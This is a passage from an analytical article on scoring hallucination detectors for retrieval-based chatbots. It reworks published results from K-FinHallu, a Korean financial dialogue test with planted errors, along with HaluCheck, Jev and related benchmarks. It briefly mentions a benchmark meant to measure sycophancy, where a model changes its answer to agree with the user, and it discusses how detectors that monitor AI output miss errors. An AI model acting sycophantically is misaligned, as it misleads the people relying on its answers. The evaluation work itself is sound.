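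The measured rates also have sampling error. A false-alarm rate of 44 in 404 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 14%, so precision at 5% prevalence could be from about 0.23 to 0.34. The actual uncertainty is larger, because Cho and colleagues built the 808 test items from only 202 base dialogues, so the replies are not independent.

### False alarms over a whole conversation

A turn-level false-alarm rate looks different to a customer who asks several questions. Suppose the bank's chatbot answers eight questions faithfully and GPT-5 checks each reply. The chance that it passes any one of them is 1 − 0.109 = 0.891. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

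1 − 0.891⁸ ≈ 0.60

Six in ten flawless conversations would then contain a blocked or flagged reply.

The errors are probably not independent, since the replies in a conversation share a topic, a history and often the same passages. If the detector misreads the rule about the three-year limit, it may wrongly flag every reply that mentions the limit. If it wrongly flags replies because of the chatbot's style, it will do so at every turn. False alarms would then cluster, as the hallucinations in AuthenHallu do, and affect fewer conversations than independent errors would.

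In an invented example, half of the conversations are easy, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and half are hard, with a rate of 19.8%. The average is still 10.9%, but the chance of at least one false alarm in eight turns falls to 49%. That chance would be 10.9% if the detector flagged either all eight replies or none, and 87% if it never flagged more than one reply per conversation. The single-reply rate alone is consistent with any value between those limits.

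In all these cases, the average number of false alarms per conversation is 8 × 0.109 = 0.87. An operator who pays reviewers by the flag can therefore budget from the turn-level rate, but finding out how many customers see a wrongly blocked reply requires counting the conversations that contain one.

### Averages over classes

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If faithful replies were the positive class, GPT-5's F1 on K-FinHallu would be 0.842 instead of 0.823. The gap widens when one class is rare. If 5% of replies were hallucinated, GPT-5's error rates would give an F1 of 0.94 for the faithful class and 0.40 for the hallucinated class.

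A macro average is the plain mean of the scores for each class, here 0.67. It gives the rare class the same weight as the common one, but the easy class still pulls the result up. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of score in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*. Their chatbot answers questions about films from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked triples such as a film, "release year" and a date. They count an answer as hallucinated if it does not match the reference answer closely enough, so their labels measure correctness more than faithfulness.

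Their detector had a macro F1 of 0.752 when a Llama model wrote the answers. Its F1 for the hallucinated class was 0.539, with a precision of 0.563 and a recall of 0.517. The F1 for the truthful class must therefore have been 2 × 0.752 − 0.539, or about 0.97. A reader who saw only the macro F1 might not guess that the detector missed almost half of the hallucinations.

The same arithmetic can check whether published scores are consistent. The precision, recall and two F1 scores of Li and colleagues' detector are consistent only if about 7% of the answers were hallucinated. The scores of their strongest baseline imply about 13%. Unless there is a misprint, the two systems were scored on sets of answers with different hallucination rates, so their F1 scores are not directly comparable. The difference probably does not explain the new detector's lead, because the lower rate puts it at a disadvantage.

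A micro average pools all the items before computing one score, so large classes dominate it. When each item has one label, the micro average of the per-class accuracies equals overall accuracy. Cho and colleagues use the micro average for their four-label test, where GPT-5 scores 0.855. The macro average of the same four accuracies is 0.757. The two averages differ mainly because GPT-5 labelled only 35% of true refusals correctly, and these make up just 52 of the 808 items.

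### Rankings and cut-offs

All the measures so far describe a detector at a single cut-off, whereas the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC) describes the whole ranking. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest.

The area has a simpler meaning, which Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, note under its statistical name, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated reply scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half:

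AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (hallucinated replies × faithful replies)

Suppose three hallucinated replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four faithful ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucinated replies score higher than four, three and two of the faithful ones, respectively, so 9 of the 12 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5.

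AUROC's formula does not include prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing tests with different mixes of replies. For the same reason, AUROC can be high even when most flags would be wrong. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that people misread ROC plots on unbalanced data because they misjudge what a low false-alarm rate means with such data. They recommend plotting precision against recall at each cut-off.

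Davis and Goadrich show that ROC and precision-recall curves can favor different rankings. They compare two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative items. The first has a lower AUROC than the second (0.813 against 0.875) but a much larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.514 against 0.038). It puts more than half of the positives near the top, where someone who can check only a few dozen items would find them, while the top of the second is mostly negatives. Davis and Goadrich also prove that if one ranking is at least as good as another at every point on one plot, the same holds on the other, so the plots can favor different rankings only when the curves cross.

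In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), Chicco and Jurman, who also recommended the MCC over F1, propose it as the standard in place of AUROC. Scores would then reflect the verdicts a user would get, but they would also depend on someone's choice of cut-off.

A detector can rank items well and still have a low F1 if the cut-off is poorly chosen, as Guo and colleagues' test of Jev on multi-turn RAGTruth shows. They used a Claude model's labels, which marked 12 of the 116 items as hallucinated, and did not check them against human labels. Jev's AUROC was 0.976, so in about 1,218 of the 1,248 pairs of one hallucinated and one non-hallucinated item, it gave the hallucinated item the higher score. At a cut-off of 0.5, its F1 was only 0.522, compared with 0.188 for flagging everything.

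With 12 hallucinated items, only two sets of counts give an F1 of 0.522. Jev either caught all 12 and raised 22 false alarms, or caught 6 and raised 5 false alarms. Both results are compatible with the AUROC. Jev would need a higher cut-off in the first case and a lower one in the second, so the published F1 and AUROC are not enough to determine which way to move it. Each hallucinated item also changes recall by more than 8 percentage points.

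Labelled examples can help set the cut-off. Across 31 benchmarks for various kinds of AI misbehaviour, Jev's median F1 was 0.706 at a cut-off of 0.5. It rose to 0.793 when Guo and colleagues chose the cut-off using ten labelled items. But on the benchmarks with validated labels, this procedure lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten items are very few when hallucinations are rare. At a prevalence of 5%, a random sample of ten replies contains no hallucinations 60% of the time. Whatever the sample size, the operator has to choose the cut-off on different replies from those used to calculate the reported score, or that score will be too high.

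### Choosing a cut-off by cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best cut-off from the costs of the four outcomes. Suppose p is the probability that a reply is hallucinated. The detector should flag the reply if the expected cost of flagging is no higher than the expected cost of passing:

p × cost(hit) + (1 − p) × cost(false alarm) ≤ p × cost(miss) + (1 − p) × cost(correct pass)

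Solving for p gives the cut-off:

p* = (cost(false alarm) − cost(correct pass)) / (cost(false alarm) − cost(correct pass) + cost(miss) − cost(hit))

If correct verdicts have zero cost, the right cut-off reduces to cost(false alarm) / (cost(false alarm) + cost(miss)). This equals 0.5 only when the two costs are equal.

Suppose that when the bank's system blocks a reply, the customer phones a branch, which costs the bank 5 euros whether or not the reply was faithful. A hit therefore costs 5 euros too. A hallucinated reply that gets through costs 50 euros on average in complaints and refunds. The cut-off is 5 / (5 + 50 − 5) = 0.10, so the bank should block a reply that has a 15% chance of being hallucinated, even though it is probably faithful. Elkan similarly notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

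Entering zero as the cost of a hit would have been an easy mistake. Elkan found a similar one in a widely used dataset on German loan applicants. Its cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Measuring every outcome against the same baseline avoids this mistake.

The choice of detector can also depend on costs. The next table compares GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B using their rates, assuming 1,000 replies, a hallucination prevalence of 5% and a cost of 5 euros per flag.

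| Cost of each hallucination that gets through | Total with GPT-5 | Total with Qwen3-32B | Total with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 1,274 | 1,425 | 2,500 |
| 20 euros | 936 | 845 | 1,000 |
| 10 euros | 824 | 652 | 500 |

GPT-5 is cheaper when misses are expensive, although its F1 at this prevalence is lower than Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B is cheaper when a miss costs 20 euros, and when a miss costs 10 euros the bank would spend least by switching detection off. With Cho and colleagues' prompt, the model outputs a single digit, so an operator could not move the cut-off to change the balance between misses and false alarms.

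**Probabilities from a different base rate.** Elkan's rule works only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the replies it scores at 0.1, about one in ten is hallucinated. A detector trained on a balanced set will usually overestimate the risk in a service where hallucinations are rare. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

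A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. If half the replies in the training set were hallucinated but only 5% of the service's replies are, the new odds are 9 × (1/19), or about 0.47, which is a probability of 0.32. Like the precision formula, this correction assumes that hallucinated and faithful replies each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed.

That assumption seems to fail for Jev. Guo and colleagues found its probabilities well calibrated when they pooled all the benchmarks, but within a single benchmark its average probability typically missed the true rate by 12.5 percentage points. A standard method that estimates the new base rate from the scores, without labels, lowered Jev's median F1. An operator would therefore need some labelled replies from its own service before trusting a cut-off based on cost.

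### Which errors matter, and whether the labels are right

The four counts give all of GPT-5's 91 misses the same weight, whatever the type of failure. Even the same error can do more harm in one case than in another. The contradictory reply applied the 1% early-repayment fee to the original loan instead of the outstanding balance. On a 20,000-euro loan, a customer who still owes 19,500 euros would expect to pay 200 euros instead of 195, while one who still owes 2,000 would expect to pay 200 instead of 20 and might decide not to repay early. Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case, as with a fraudulent card payment that costs the bank the amount of the payment, but someone has to supply those costs.

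All the scores also depend on the labels being correct. Suppose a detector is perfect, the prevalence is 5%, and annotators mislabel 5% of the replies in each class. Among 1,000 replies, they would on average label 47.5 of the 50 hallucinated ones correctly and 47.5 faithful ones as hallucinated. The detector flags the 50 real hallucinations, of which 47.5 are labelled hallucinated, so its measured precision is 0.95. Its measured recall is only 0.50, because half of the 95 replies labelled hallucinated are faithful. A perfect detector would get an F1 of 0.66, and no one could tell from the four counts that the annotators had made the mistakes.

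Labels can also be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. One benchmark that Guo and colleagues used is supposed to identify sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, but they found that its label recorded whether the answer was wrong. When they added the correct answer to Jev's input, Jev's AUROC on the official label rose from 0.540 to 0.941. The same change lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288 on a label that recorded whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion.

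## A controlled test with planted errors: Korean financial dialogues

Most of the scores calculated above come from K-FinHallu, a test with planted errors. Cho and colleagues took faithful conversations and changed one reply in each, so they knew which reply was wrong and in what way. They also published results by type of error, which show what each detector caught and missed in more detail than its F1 score.

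### From official documents to planted errors

The dialogues are built from a public collection of Korean financial documents with questions and answers. The collection also marks the text that supports each answer. Cho and colleagues call this text the clue. The 272 test documents come from the Financial Supervisory Service, which oversees Korea's banks and insurers, and the Korea Consumer Agency. The training documents come from other bodies, mainly the Bank of Korea and the Financial Services Commission, so a detector trained on them has not seen the test documents.

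Two copies of GPT-4o then held conversations of four to eight turns. The copy playing the user picked a question about the same document or a closely related passage, and the copy playing the assistant answered from the right passage and its clue. A language model scored the conversations for qualities such as correctness and coherence, and Cho and colleagues dropped about a quarter of those in the test set. Four annotators, two of them financial experts, reviewed the rest and corrected them where necessary.

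Each question comes with ten passages. At least one contains the answer if the question is answerable; otherwise all ten are hard negatives, which resemble the question but lack the answer. Hard negatives are difficult to collect because a similar passage often gives the answer in other words. A language model checked whether each candidate answered the question and, separately, whether it contained or supported the clue. Only passages that did neither were kept, and annotators inspected all of them. If a passage containing the answer had been kept by mistake, a correct reply based on it would have been labeled a "false acceptance".

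GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash each planted one error in each of the 202 finished conversations.

| Type | How the error gets in | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The model changes one or two key terms, qualifiers or numbers | 158 |
| Unverifiable | The model inserts a phrase of fewer than five words that the documents do not support | 78 |
| Irrelevant | The model edits the reply so that it ignores a condition or addresses another aspect of the topic | 77 |
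| False refusal | A fixed refusal replaces the reply, and the passages stay | 52 |
| False acceptance | Ten hard negatives replace the passages, and the reply stays | 39 |

Each of these 404 items has a faithful counterpart. The published accuracies fit only if the faithful half consists of 352 answers and 52 true refusals. The counterpart of a false refusal therefore seems to be the same refusal with hard negatives in place of the original passages. (These sizes make 91 of the 808 questions unanswerable, or 11.3%, whereas Cho and colleagues give 9.7%.)

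Small edits barely change an answer's length, which in some other tests helps reveal whether the answer is hallucinated. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) found that hallucinated answers in PHANTOM, an English test built on US company filings, average 77 words and faithful ones 35. A detector could therefore do fairly well on PHANTOM by counting words.

Someone has to check planted errors, because a language model asked to produce them does not always succeed. When one was asked to plant nine kinds, between 66% and 100% of its attempts produced a real hallucination, depending on the kind. For K-FinHallu's test set, annotators reviewed every planted error and revised it where needed. Some labels are probably still debatable, since in a sample of 40 items the annotators agreed only 85% of the time on whether an edit was of the intended type.

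However, reviewing planted errors cannot make them typical of the mistakes a chatbot makes on its own. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination tests, that planted errors may carry traces of the procedure that made them, so a good score on them may not carry over to a chatbot's own mistakes. All five types occur in replies that models write freely and in a deployed financial chatbot, but in very different proportions.

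### A clean history

Cho and colleagues don't say where each test conversation stops, but their statistics leave little doubt that it stops at the judged reply. The original conversations have at least four turns, while the test items have between one and eight, with an average of 3.72. A one-turn item is possible only if the conversation stops at the judged reply. Because each conversation has a single planted error, every earlier reply in it is faithful.

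A detector can therefore treat the history as a reliable source without lowering its score on this test. In a live chat, a detector that did so would miss any error that repeats an earlier one. The test also has no replies in which the chatbot withdraws an earlier mistake. Guo and colleagues found that Jev wrongly flagged such replies. The test has no replies with two errors either, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that compounding errors are outside its scope.

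A detector may even be able to catch many of the planted contradictions of earlier turns without reading those turns. The original reply agreed with both the passages and the history, so changing a number in it will often contradict both. Results are broken down by error type and by the model that injected the error, but not by turn, so they don't show whether detection gets harder as a conversation grows.

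### Four labels instead of two

The 12 models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and results for newer ones do not seem to have appeared yet. Chen, Zhu and Wang discussed K-FinHallu in November 2026 but did not rerun it. Scores from tests that define hallucination differently can't substitute for such results. For example, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a prompt under which the judge compares an answer with a reference answer and does not penalise correct extra details. K-FinHallu's false acceptances would pass that check, because the original answers are right and only the evidence is missing.

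With two labels, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the best F1, followed by Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, and no other model got above 0.756.

The four-label run separates the two kinds of refusal and groups the other four types of error under "hallucination". The last column below is the macro average.

| Detector | Faithful answer (352) | Hallucination (352) | False refusal (52) | True refusal (52) | All 808 | Mean of classes |
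|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.904 | 0.346 | 0.855 | 0.757 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.940 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.596 | 0.853 | 0.780 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.946 | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.538 | 0.845 | 0.772 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.969 | 0.551 | 0.654 | 0.596 | 0.743 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o | 0.835 | 0.642 | 0.096 | 0.654 | 0.692 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.756 | 0.682 | 0.000 | 0.942 | 0.687 | 0.595 |

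GPT-5 is now first, but by only two replies (691 correct against 689 for Gemini-2.5-Pro). If each class counts equally, it drops behind both Gemini models because it recognised only 18 of the 52 true refusals. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy (23% to 48%) lies below 50%, so GPT-5 probably misclassifies most justified refusals of this kind.

The paper's main results table merges the two refusal classes and shows GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B tied at 0.625, with each labelling 65 of the 104 refusals correctly. GPT-5 correctly labelled 47 false refusals and 18 true ones, while Qwen3-32B correctly labelled 34 and 31. A bank that wants to find customers who were wrongly turned away would prefer GPT-5, if it could tolerate many false alarms.

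A system that labelled every refusal "true refusal" without looking at the passages would get a merged score of 0.5. Compared with that baseline, 0.625 is a modest result, and Llama-3.3-70B's 0.471 is worse.

Splitting the classes again only partly solves the problem. Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.942 on true refusals alone, far above GPT-5, but it does so by doing almost exactly what the fixed rule does. Cho and colleagues note that the open-source and Korean models mostly predict one kind of refusal and ignore the other. If Llama-3.3-70B labelled all 52 false refusals "true refusal", that label was right 49 times out of 101. Checking this requires a confusion matrix, which shows the wrong labels as well as the right ones, and none has been published for the four-label run.

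### The list of labels changes the verdict

The refusal scores look even stranger beside the two-label results by error type. The next table shows how many of the same 52 false refusals each model flagged as hallucinations in the two-label run and how many it labelled correctly in the four-label run. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Flagged, two labels | Correct label, four labels |
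|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 47 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 37 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B is the best of these five at catching false refusals judging by the middle column, but can't catch them at all judging by the last. Both prompts define a false refusal in nearly the same words, as a refusal despite sufficient evidence in the documents.

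A likely explanation is that Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o detect refusals by their wording and assign the label that seems to fit best, which is "hallucination" when there are two labels and usually "true refusal" when there are four. If so, they would also have flagged most of the true refusals as hallucinations in the two-label run, but Cho and colleagues do not break down that run's false alarms. GPT-5's count hardly changes between the two prompts.

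Guo and colleagues found that wording had a milder effect on Jev. Replacing a generic question with one about faithfulness to the source raised Jev's AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.788 to 0.880. A detection score therefore applies to a model and its prompt together, and an operator who edits the prompt should measure again.

### Where GPT-5's false alarms fall

In a third run, the models labelled each reply as "no hallucination" or as one of the five types of error. For this run Cho and colleagues do publish confusion matrices, for GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. In GPT-5's matrix below, each column is a true label, with the number of replies that have it, and each row is an answer GPT-5 gave.

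| GPT-5's answer | Truly faithful (404) | Truly contradictory (158) | Truly unverifiable (78) | Truly irrelevant (77) | Truly a false refusal (52) | Truly a false acceptance (39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 360 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Contradictory | 7 | 110 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Unverifiable | 3 | 20 | 51 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Irrelevant | 3 | 4 | 2 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| False refusal | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
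| False acceptance | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

GPT-5 raised 44 false alarms, and in 29 of them it labeled a faithful reply a false refusal. That label makes sense only for a reply that declines to answer, so these 29 were almost certainly true refusals. If so, GPT-5's overall false-alarm rate of 10.9% combines at least 29 false alarms on the 52 true refusals (56%) with at most 15 on the 352 faithful answers (4%).

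The two-label run also produced 44 false alarms, but it used a different prompt and may have wrongly flagged different replies, so the breakdown may not apply to it. Gemini-2.5-Pro shows the same pattern less strongly, with 22 of its 45 false alarms labelled as false refusals.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the closed models treat refusal as a bad sign. Suppose a fifth of a bank chatbot's replies are justified refusals, and reviewers read everything that GPT-5 flags. If it flags 56% of those refusals, about 11% of all replies would reach the reviewers only because the chatbot correctly admitted that it had no answer.

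### Naming the cause

On the six-label task, Cho and colleagues average the F1 scores of the five error types. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest, at 0.725, followed by GPT-5 at 0.717. Qwen3-32B scored 0.492, GPT-4o 0.289, and the two Korean models less than 0.04. Because scores were lower than on the two-label task, Cho and colleagues conclude that diagnosing a hallucination is harder than detecting it.

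The conclusion is clearly right for GPT-4o, whose two-label F1 was 0.733. GPT-5's weakness looks milder in the matrix. It flagged 331 of the 404 hallucinated replies and named the type correctly in 283 of those, or 85%. It missed 73 and mislabelled 48, so most of its shortfall came from missed hallucinations. Gemini-2.5-Pro named the type correctly in 87% of the replies it rightly flagged.

GPT-5's most common mix-up was labeling a contradictory reply as unverifiable, which happened 20 times. These two types are hard to tell apart. If the loan terms list a 1% fee and the reply gives 2%, the reply contradicts the terms, but nothing in the terms supports 2% either. The mix-up makes no difference to an operator who blocks both types.

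GPT-5 labeled 11 of 39 false acceptances as unverifiable. This error matters more to someone trying to repair the system. An unverifiable detail suggests that the chatbot embellished a good passage, whereas a false acceptance means that the search returned no passage with the answer and the chatbot should have declined or searched again.

Cho and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's planted contradictory errors into four causes and tested the Qwen3 models at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models missed fewer changed numbers and altered qualifiers, but they improved very little on swapped financial terms. One swap replaces "equal installment" with "equal principal". With equal installments, a borrower pays the same amount every month. With equal principal, she repays the same portion of the loan every month plus interest on the remainder, so her payments start higher and fall over time. A reply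 with this swap can get every figure in the document right and still mislead her about how much she will pay each month.

This is limited evidence for Cho and colleagues' inference that even frontier models struggle with Korean financial vocabulary. The comparison by size covers only one family of open models, and GPT-4o planted only 79 contradictory errors, divided among the four causes. GPT-5 and Gemini have not yet been tested for the same weakness.

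Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for diagnosis in their English results. Their prompted detector was right 80.2% of the time on whether an answer was hallucinated, but named the kind of error correctly only 44.7% of the time. It never correctly assigned two of the nine kinds, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its prompt did not offer those labels properly. About 89% of the 4,086 answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have scored higher than the detector's 80.2%.

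They then built a detector that decides whether there is an error before naming it, and reached 95.6% and 56.1%. But this version also receives the correct answer for comparison, which a chatbot's operator does not have when a customer asks a question, so its scores can't be compared with K-FinHallu's to show progress on the same problem.

The first detector missed only 7% of wrong numbers but 38% of reasoning errors. Within most kinds of error, it did worse on answers that were further from the correct one. This is a little surprising, since test makers generally treat small edits as the hard case. K-FinHallu offers some support for this pattern. In its two-label run, GPT-5 caught 84% of contradictory replies, where a word or number had changed, and 62% of irrelevant ones.

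### Two models plant different errors

Cho and colleagues used two models to plant the errors so that the test would not depend on the kinds of errors one model tends to produce. The next table shows, for each planting model, the share of its errors that two of the detectors caught in the two-label run.

| Type | GPT-5, errors by GPT-4o | GPT-5, errors by Gemini | Qwen3-32B, errors by GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B, errors by Gemini |
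|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Unverifiable | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Irrelevant | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| False acceptance | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| False refusal | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| All 202 errors | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The difference is largest for irrelevant replies. GPT-5 caught 33 of the 40 written by GPT-4o but only 15 of the 37 written by Gemini, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o's replies tended to wander off topic, while Gemini's used a neighbouring fact from the same document. In one case, the user asks when the authorities will start monitoring how money-market funds prepare for a new valuation rule. The reply instead gives the date the rule takes effect, which appears in the same timeline. The passages support every word of the reply, so a detector can catch the error only by comparing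 the reply closely with the question.

Cho and colleagues describe the gaps for the other types as modest, within about ten percentage points, but for unverifiable replies the gap is 15 points for GPT-5 and 23 for both Qwen3-32B and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The false-acceptance row gives an idea of how much scores can vary without any difference in writing, because neither model wrote anything for those items. The original reply stays and only the passages change. GPT-5 still scored 0.90 on one set and 0.74 on the other. The sets contain 20 and 19 items, so the gap could be due to chance or to a difference in the turns that the two models selected.

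The results give no sign that a model misses errors because it planted them itself. Gemini-2.5-Flash detected 79% of its own planted errors and 89% of GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro also had more difficulty detecting the Gemini-2.5-Flash errors.

GPT-5's recall would have been 84% if the test had used only errors written by GPT-4o, and 71% if it had used only errors written by Gemini, even though both models followed the same instructions and their errors passed the same human review. This 13-point difference is larger than the gap in recall between most of the leading detectors.

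The choice of injecting model doesn't always matter this much. *HalluPeer* (2026) covers errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. Its detectors learned from errors planted by a Qwen model, and when Mistral and Llama models planted the test errors instead, F1 on the main detection task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Perhaps its instructions were less open to interpretation than "irrelevant" is.

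### Training a small detector

Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as a detector. They generated its 2,624 training items with the same pipeline, except that GPT-4o was the only model injecting errors and a language model replaced the human reviewers. They adjusted a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model, and training took about four hours on eight graphics cards.

One version learned to output only the label, while the other also learned to write a short rationale first. The rationale follows a template. It states whether the documents contain the clue, quotes the clue if they do, states whether the question is answerable, and then judges the reply.

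| Qwen3-8B | Faithful answer | Hallucination | False refusal | True refusal | All 808 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.986 | 0.446 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.688 |
| Trained on labels | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.692 | 0.822 |
| Trained on labels and rationales | 0.972 | 0.864 | 0.654 | 0.846 | 0.896 |

The version trained with rationales got 33 more replies right than GPT-5. Training on labels alone improved the overall score but made the model much worse at recognising false refusals. It recognised 9 of 52, compared with 34 for the version trained with rationales and 47 for GPT-5. The improvement with rationales fits the test's design, because both kinds of refusal use the same fixed text. The model can only tell them apart by looking for the evidence, and the template makes it do that before it answers.

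Part of the gain may come from the clues rather than the reasoning itself. In each answerable training example, the rationale identifies the text that supports the answer, while the label-only version is trained without this information. A bank that wanted to copy the method would need documents with the evidence marked.

A more serious concern is that the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's editing patterns rather than to detect hallucinations. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) argues that when one fixed model generates all the training errors, its patterns gradually become easy for the detector to recognise, and further training stops helping. Half of the test errors also come from GPT-4o, and Cho and colleagues do not report the trained model's results separately for each model that injected errors.

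Familiarity with GPT-4o's edits can't account for the whole result. The trained model correctly labelled 304 of the 352 items in the hallucination class. GPT-4o produced 178 of the 352, and Gemini produced the other 174. Even if the model got all of GPT-4o's items right, it must also have caught 126 of Gemini's, or 72%. GPT-5 caught 69% of the same 174 in the two-label run, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differ.

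Performance on planted errors may not transfer to real ones. In *HalluPeer*, a detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real peer reviews. But it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors, or about 250, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

### Does a gate need more than yes or no?

A gate is a detector that either blocks a reply or lets it through, so it is natural to score it with two labels. Belikova and Rykov accept that binary labels suit filtering and overall comparisons of systems, but point out that these labels don't distinguish between contradictions, unsupported additions and faulty inferences.

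K-FinHallu partly supports this position. The same three models score highest with two labels and with four. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between two-label and four-label accuracy is 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. Replacing two-label accuracy with F1 lowers the correlation to 0.73, mainly because Llama-3.3-70B drops from fourth to ninth. The two-label run would have been enough to separate strong detectors from weak ones. Longer lists of labels also cause problems, such as GPT-4o's collapse on false refusals.

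However, asking for a type does not have to make the yes-or-no verdict worse. When GPT-5's six labels are merged into two, it has 331 hits and 44 false alarms, compared with 313 and 44 when asked for two labels directly. Its F1 rises from 0.823 to 0.850. Gemini-2.5-Pro gains 14 hits but also 14 false alarms. These are single runs, but they give an operator no reason to avoid asking for the type, even if only the yes-or-no verdict will be used.

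The stronger objection to a two-label score is that it counts blocks that make no difference to the customer. Suppose the bank's gate replaces each blocked reply with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." If it blocks a refusal, true or false, the customer still gets no answer. For this gate, neither case should count, but the binary score treats blocking a true refusal as a false alarm and blocking a false one as a hit.

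Leaving refusals out changes GPT-5's results considerably. In the six-label run, it flagged 286 of the 352 hallucinated answers (81%) and at most about 4% of the faithful ones. If 5% of a service's answers were hallucinated, about half of GPT-5's flags would be correct at these rates, compared with 28% at the run's overall rates, which include refusals. An operator who looked only at the binary score might reject a gate that would work quite well.

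If a gate instead sends flagged replies to human reviewers, every flagged refusal takes a reviewer's time, and a correctly flagged false refusal may get the customer her answer after all. The same detector can therefore be a good choice for one gate and a poor one for the other, and only the results by class show which gate it suits.

Some problems with gates have nothing to do with error types. *FinVerify* (2026) tested a language-model judge as a gate meant to pass correct answers to questions about financial reports and reject wrong ones. On one set of 600 questions, 93.1% of the answers the judge passed were correct, compared with 90.9% with no gate at all. To gain those two points, the judge rejected 338 of the 541 correct answers. Publishing the false-alarm rate next to the precision would have shown this without further labels.

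The mix of errors is harder to account for with only two labels. GPT-5's recall of 0.775 comes from a test in which 39% of the errors are contradictions. If a chatbot's errors were mostly answers to a neighbouring question, like Gemini's planted errors, GPT-5's recall would be closer to 0.41. An operator that knew the recall for each type of error, and roughly how many of each type its own chatbot makes, could estimate the detector's recall on its service.

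## Other planted-error tests: finding where the error starts, and detectors that may say "uncertain"

HaluCheck is a larger test with planted errors in which the conversation continues after the error, whereas K-FinHallu has no later turns. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 42,000 pairs in Chinese and English, most of them a clean item and a copy containing errors. Detectors must identify whether there is an error and where it began, and they may answer "uncertain".

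### A test of facts and a test of faithfulness

The text part of HaluCheck tests whether detectors can find factual errors. Language models altered names, numbers and details in Wikipedia passages and in answers to general-knowledge questions. The detector gets the altered text without a source and is prompted to compare it with real-world facts. A good score therefore depends heavily on the detector's own knowledge. When Qiu and colleagues gave five Qwen3 models web search results, detection improved and the models answered "uncertain" less often.

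The agent part tests faithfulness over many steps, so it is closer to a monitored conversation. An agent is a language model that works through a task by planning, calling tools such as a flight search, and reading the results. The record of a run is called a trajectory. Models planted the errors by changing one turn in each of thousands of existing trajectories, then rewriting the later turns to fit. In an example from the detector's prompt, the user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the agent searches for flights to Berlin and presents the result as a Paris flight. The detector can catch this by comparing the search with the request, without any general knowledge. But it reads the whole trajectory, including what happened after the mistake, whereas a live monitor would have to judge the Berlin search as it happened.

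Errors in both parts are graded as obvious, moderate or subtle. On text, the models caught an average of 87.5% of the obvious errors, 76.7% of the moderate ones and 81.6% of the subtle ones. Subtle errors may have been easier to catch than moderate ones because some passages with subtle errors also had an invented detail added, which gave the models one more thing to catch.

### Detection and root-turn accuracy

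Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models, five of which are shown in the table. The published rates are consistent with 2,000 trajectories per language, half of them hallucinated, in which case guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: root-turn accuracy | English: accuracy | English: root-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini3.1-Pro | 64.55% | 54.93% | 72.28% | 76.16% |
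| GPT5.4 | 50.45% | 57.09% | 72.36% | 73.31% |
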